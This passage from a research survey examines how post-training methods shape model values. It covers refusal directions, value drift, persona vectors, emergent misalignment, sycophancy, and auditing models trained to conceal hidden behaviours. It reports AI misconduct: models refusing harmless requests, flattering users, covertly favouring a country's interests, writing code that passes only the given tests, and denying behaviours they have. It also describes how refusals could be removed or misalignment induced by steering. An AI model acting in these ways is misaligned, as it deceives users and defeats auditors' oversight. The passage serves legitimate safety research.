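The SFT loss rewards a model for predicting the words of an explanation, whether or not the explanation affects the decision. A model could therefore learn to produce a suitable paragraph about harm the same way it learns to produce "I'm sorry".

A model's decision can contradict its stated reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an SFT model concluded in its reasoning that it should fulfill a harmless request for a story, but then refused. DPO fixed this case. Kim and colleagues saw TARS, under attack, write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then give a safe final answer. The safe answer can hardly have followed from the harmful text before it.

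A model can also learn a set of principles without adopting them as its own. Kutasov and colleagues tested models that had been trained on documents about the constitution. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. However, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to resist blackmail more often, so they had not merely memorised it.

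Written reasoning sometimes affects a model's behavior. It helped sustain refusals in the reasoning model that Yang, Meier and colleagues studied. But it could do this even if the model had learned only that a paragraph about danger normally comes before a refusal.

Researchers could test whether a model's refusals depend on the reasons it gives by changing a fact behind one of those reasons. They could teach a model that an invented chemical is poisonous and train it to refuse requests to add the chemical to food, citing the poison as its reason. They could then use separate documents to teach it that the chemical is a harmless sweetener. If the refusal depends on the reason, it should disappear without further training on the requests. If the reason is only a surface pattern, the model should keep refusing even though it can correctly state that the chemical is safe.

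An attacker could remove a refusal that passed this test by teaching the model a false fact. Its resistance to other kinds of removal would need a separate experiment. Researchers could train one model on refusals with relevant reasons and another on the same refusals with reasons of equal length taken from unrelated prompts. They would match how often and how firmly the two models refuse, then fine-tune both on the same harmful examples. If relevant reasons make refusal more durable, the first model should need more fine-tuning before it complies. If both models start complying at the same rate, the relevant reasons have not tied refusal to the model's knowledge in a way that protects it from fine-tuning.

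## Values other than refusal

Refusal is a convenient test case because it usually begins in the first few words of an answer and uses a few stock phrases. Qi and colleagues found that training can teach refusal largely by changing the first few tokens. Honesty and concern for others have no standard opening. Training could hardly teach honesty through the first few tokens, because a model can flatter a user in the third paragraph of an answer or mislead by leaving something out.

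Researchers have also studied political opinions, flattery and a general tendency to give harmful advice. Few of these studies compare training methods, and fewer still look inside the models.

### Which stage of training sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the opinions that models express change during post-training. They started from base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) and asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates over a topic's questions to get the model's "value" on it. This measures behaviour, and the study did not examine hidden states or weights.

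SFT changed the models' opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. In the smaller Llama model, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. SFT on Alpaca hardly affected neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both changes reflected the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

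The researchers then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses a fixed target margin instead of a reference model. They conclude that this stage barely changed the models' values, but in their results on climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, and by only 0.01 with DPO.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mainly in style and express much the same opinions. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards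 opposition, which it had rarely expressed after SFT.

Preference training can change an expressed value if the two answers in a pair differ on that value, and the size of the change depends on the algorithm. The researchers attribute PPO's weak effect to its KL penalty, and reducing the penalty did allow larger shifts. The model may also have written few opposing answers for PPO to reward.

The experiment is weaker evidence that SFT is especially effective at setting values, because SFT was always the first stage of post-training and the researchers did not run it on the preferred answers from their new pairs. Some of the neutrality learned from WildChat may also be evasiveness, because GPT-3.5 wrote its answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

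*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It used either SFT or DPO, with the same answer pairs and budget, to train models to give the answers typical of particular demographic groups. DPO produced the larger improvement in 83% of 52 comparisons. It also had fewer side effects. SFT made the models' answers more direct in all 52 cases, by more than one point on a five-point scale, while DPO left directness close to its original level.

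This may be because a trait that both answers share, such as a blunt style, largely cancels out of the DPO loss, as shared tokens do. The result also fits Sasaki and Sato's finding that DPO on one goal interferes less with another. Measuring effective rank in these pairs of models would show whether DPO's change is also narrower inside the network.

### Answers that a model withholds

A model that declines to answer a question may lack the answer or may be withholding it. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases. They gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the models' answers with the survey results. They were most interested in 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

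When a model refused, the researchers took the probabilities it had given to the possible answer numbers at the first token, ignored all other tokens, and calculated the expected answer. They scored it as

score = 1 − |predicted answer − survey average| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 4, a prediction of 3 scores 0.8 if the survey average is 2.4.

On the 29 sensitive questions, the predictions behind refusals scored 0.025 higher on average than the predictions behind answers. This suggests that the models often had a reasonable answer available when they refused. But the advantage was less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 sensitive questions. The refused questions still did slightly better there when the researchers compared the full range of answers instead of the averages.

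The models often refused 11 of the 29 questions even though they were accurate when they did answer. They answered another 9 readily but inaccurately, so they seem to lack the knowledge in those cases. Changing the prompt can get a model to answer a question it had refused. When the researchers asked the DPO version of Tülu 3 to answer as a Qatari whether it would support a woman as president or prime minister, it refused. When they asked how an average Qatari would respond, it chose 2, matching the survey average of 2.0.

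#### The case for the DPO stage

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that DPO introduces this suppression. They could compare training stages because some developers publish a checkpoint after each one. The *Tulu 3* (2024) release, for example, includes checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. The table shows their results for another model family with these checkpoints, OLMo-3, at 32 billion parameters.

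| Checkpoint | Sensitive questions refused (%) | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 0.667 |

DPO doubled the refusal rate, but the remaining answers did not become less accurate, as we would expect if the model were withholding answers it could still produce. Reinforcement learning added 17.1 points to the refusal rate and DPO added only 9.3, so DPO cannot be the only source of the increase.

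The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Tülu 3's hidden states at layer 17. In the final model, they found a feature that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions and none of the harmless ones. Setting such features to zero raised the answer predicted from that layer by an average of 0.29 scale points on sensitive questions, in both the DPO checkpoint and the final model. It had no effect on harmless questions, which is expected because the features are inactive there. The effect on sensitive questions was positive for only 19 of 30 autoencoders in the DPO checkpoint and 16 of 30 in the final model. The comparison also leaves out the SFT checkpoint, so it cannot show that the feature appeared during DPO. The SFT checkpoint is public, so others could test it.

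The evidence that the suppression happens at layer 17 is also weak. In the DPO checkpoint, removing the refusal direction at any single layer reduced refusals by at least 80%, and layer 17 was the only layer where removing it eliminated them. But removing random directions at layer 17 reduced refusals by 88%, so most of the effect did not depend on choosing the refusal direction.

Patching gave a clearer result. In 48 cases, the DPO checkpoint answered a question for one country but refused it for another. Copying the hidden states at layer 18 from the answered run into the refused run produced an answer in 42 cases, while copying in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7. These states can clearly affect whether the model refuses. They may also have carried over the first country's answer, so the result does not prove that the model was suppressing an answer for the second.

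Here, post-training seems to preserve the model's knowledge of other people's values. Du and colleagues' stable truthfulness directions likewise reflect an ability to judge whether statements are true. Neither finding shows that a value guiding the model's own behaviour would also survive post-training.

### Directions for character traits

The method for finding a refusal direction also works for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) find persona vectors. Their method starts from a plain description of a trait and automatically collects activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and it can steer a model towards the trait or away from it.

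*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait the model showed afterwards. Developers could therefore check data against the vectors before training on it. This check can catch data that looks harmless. For example, training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined to evil.

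Persona vectors help explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

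#### Whether separate training runs converge

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same model do seem to converge. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned version. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

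*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports tips. Their hidden states had shifted in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on an index of similarity, compared with 0.11 for randomly generated changes of similar form. This shared direction also seems to have existed before the harmful training. Nadaf showed the original model identical answers after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and extracted a small set of directions from the difference in its hidden states. When Nadaf added these directions to the original model's hidden states, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

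All three runs used SFT on similar data, so the result does not show that different training methods converge. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers, but their main feature comparison covered only fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. Comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning, would answer the question directly.

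They did find one difference in behaviour between the methods. Models without prior safety training became much more misaligned than models with it under reinforcement learning, but safety training made no clear difference under SFT. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, and the same may be true of refusal.

#### Whether removing the direction removes the behaviour

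In Nadaf's experiment, the effect of removing the directions depended on when he removed them. Removing them from the hidden states throughout the harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The model also failed to learn the bad advice in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from that data in general. Removing the same directions after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

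This effect is much smaller than the one Arditi and colleagues got for refusal, but they removed their direction at every layer, whereas Nadaf intervened at only three. The remaining misalignment could come from other directions or from the layers he didn't change. Three attempts to edit the directions out of the weights also failed. In one, the edit deleted only 0.3% of the weight change from fine-tuning, so a better-targeted edit might still work.

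In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked at components instead. They fine-tuned a separate version of Qwen2.5-3B on each of the same three kinds of bad advice, then ranked each version's attention heads by how much they moved the hidden state towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. The researchers then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to nine prompts.

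| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

A few heads therefore carry a large part of the behaviour, but misalignment persisted in all three versions without them.

As with refusal, a direction can trigger a behaviour without the model depending on it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a single feature that made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, weakening the features that triggered the most misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour. The strongest features in Gemma 2 also produced different kinds of bad behaviour, including delusions of grandeur and rigid views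 on gender.

Further training worked faster. In the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers with about 120 examples of secure code. With the same amount of correct health advice, only 0.5% of answers were misaligned. But even after longer training on health advice, the model was more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes work in which, after later harmless training, misalignment no longer showed up on general tests but persisted on prompts resembling the original data. A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions can be as misleading here as it was for the backdoors that returned after pirate training.

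### Sycophancy and its several forms

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, is harder to treat as one disposition. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions in Qwen3-30B for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones. Steering along the first direction changed sycophantic agreement but left genuine agreement almost unchanged. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) instead separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions, and reports better results from steering each with its own vector than from using one combined vector.

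Refusal also has several types, but one mixed direction removed most of them. The directions for sycophancy are harder to separate from useful behaviour, because a model that never gives in to pressure will also ignore valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether DPO, SFT on the preferred answers alone, or steering could reduce one fault without causing the other. All three often improved one behaviour but worsened the other. The directions for the two behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84, which may explain why changing the training method did not solve the problem.

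There is also little evidence that sycophancy is specific to one training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 by how far each example pointed along a sycophancy direction. SFT and preference examples had similar scores. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the direction that steered sycophancy best came from an SFT checkpoint alone. It worked better than one calculated across the SFT and DPO checkpoints, but it also used answers with explicit phrases of agreement, so its advantage may come from the wording.

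The same training can push two dispositions in opposite directions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models that had deliberately been given bad behaviour and trained them to be more consistent with their own answers. Two of the training methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of the runs, but every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. So a finding that a self-training method strengthens refusal would be weak evidence about its effect on honesty.

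*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes a control that would be useful in future comparisons. It used DPO to reduce sycophancy, and also ran DPO on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled at random. The shuffled version gets the same number of updates but has no consistent preference to learn, so any internal change that appears in both versions comes from training in general. Most of the refusal studies cannot rule out this explanation for the changes they found.

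### Whether auditors can find a hidden behaviour

Researchers need to know which prompts to compare to find a refusal direction, but someone checking a model for an unknown bias or loyalty doesn't know which prompts to use. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how the training method affects the search for unknown behaviours. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests.

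The researchers taught each behaviour through SFT on one of two kinds of data. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either SFT on answers without confessions or KTO, a preference method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. KTO also used the original confessions as bad examples.

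An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Its average success rate across different sets of tools was 51.3% on models trained with documents and SFT, and 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. The training method can therefore greatly affect whether auditors find a hidden behaviour.

These two groups differ in both data and loss. Training on documents and training on conversations both used the SFT loss, so the gap between them comes from the data. The comparison between SFT and KTO is closer to a test of the loss, but it concerns how the models learned to conceal a behaviour they already had, and KTO also used bad examples that SFT did not.

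Tools that read or changed hidden states helped the agent only in the easiest group, the models trained with documents and SFT, where they raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained with conversations and SFT, and lowered success by more than 3 percentage points in both KTO groups. This could mean that KTO leaves weaker internal traces, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare the models' directions or weight changes.

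The documents may also have made detection easier without changing how the behaviour is stored, because they describe it in words that the model can repeat. One of the best tools let the models continue raw text from many openings. With it, the agent identified the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on models trained with documents and SFT. In other cases the agent missed evidence that its tools had found. One model secretly wrote code that passed only the given tests, and the tools found internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.
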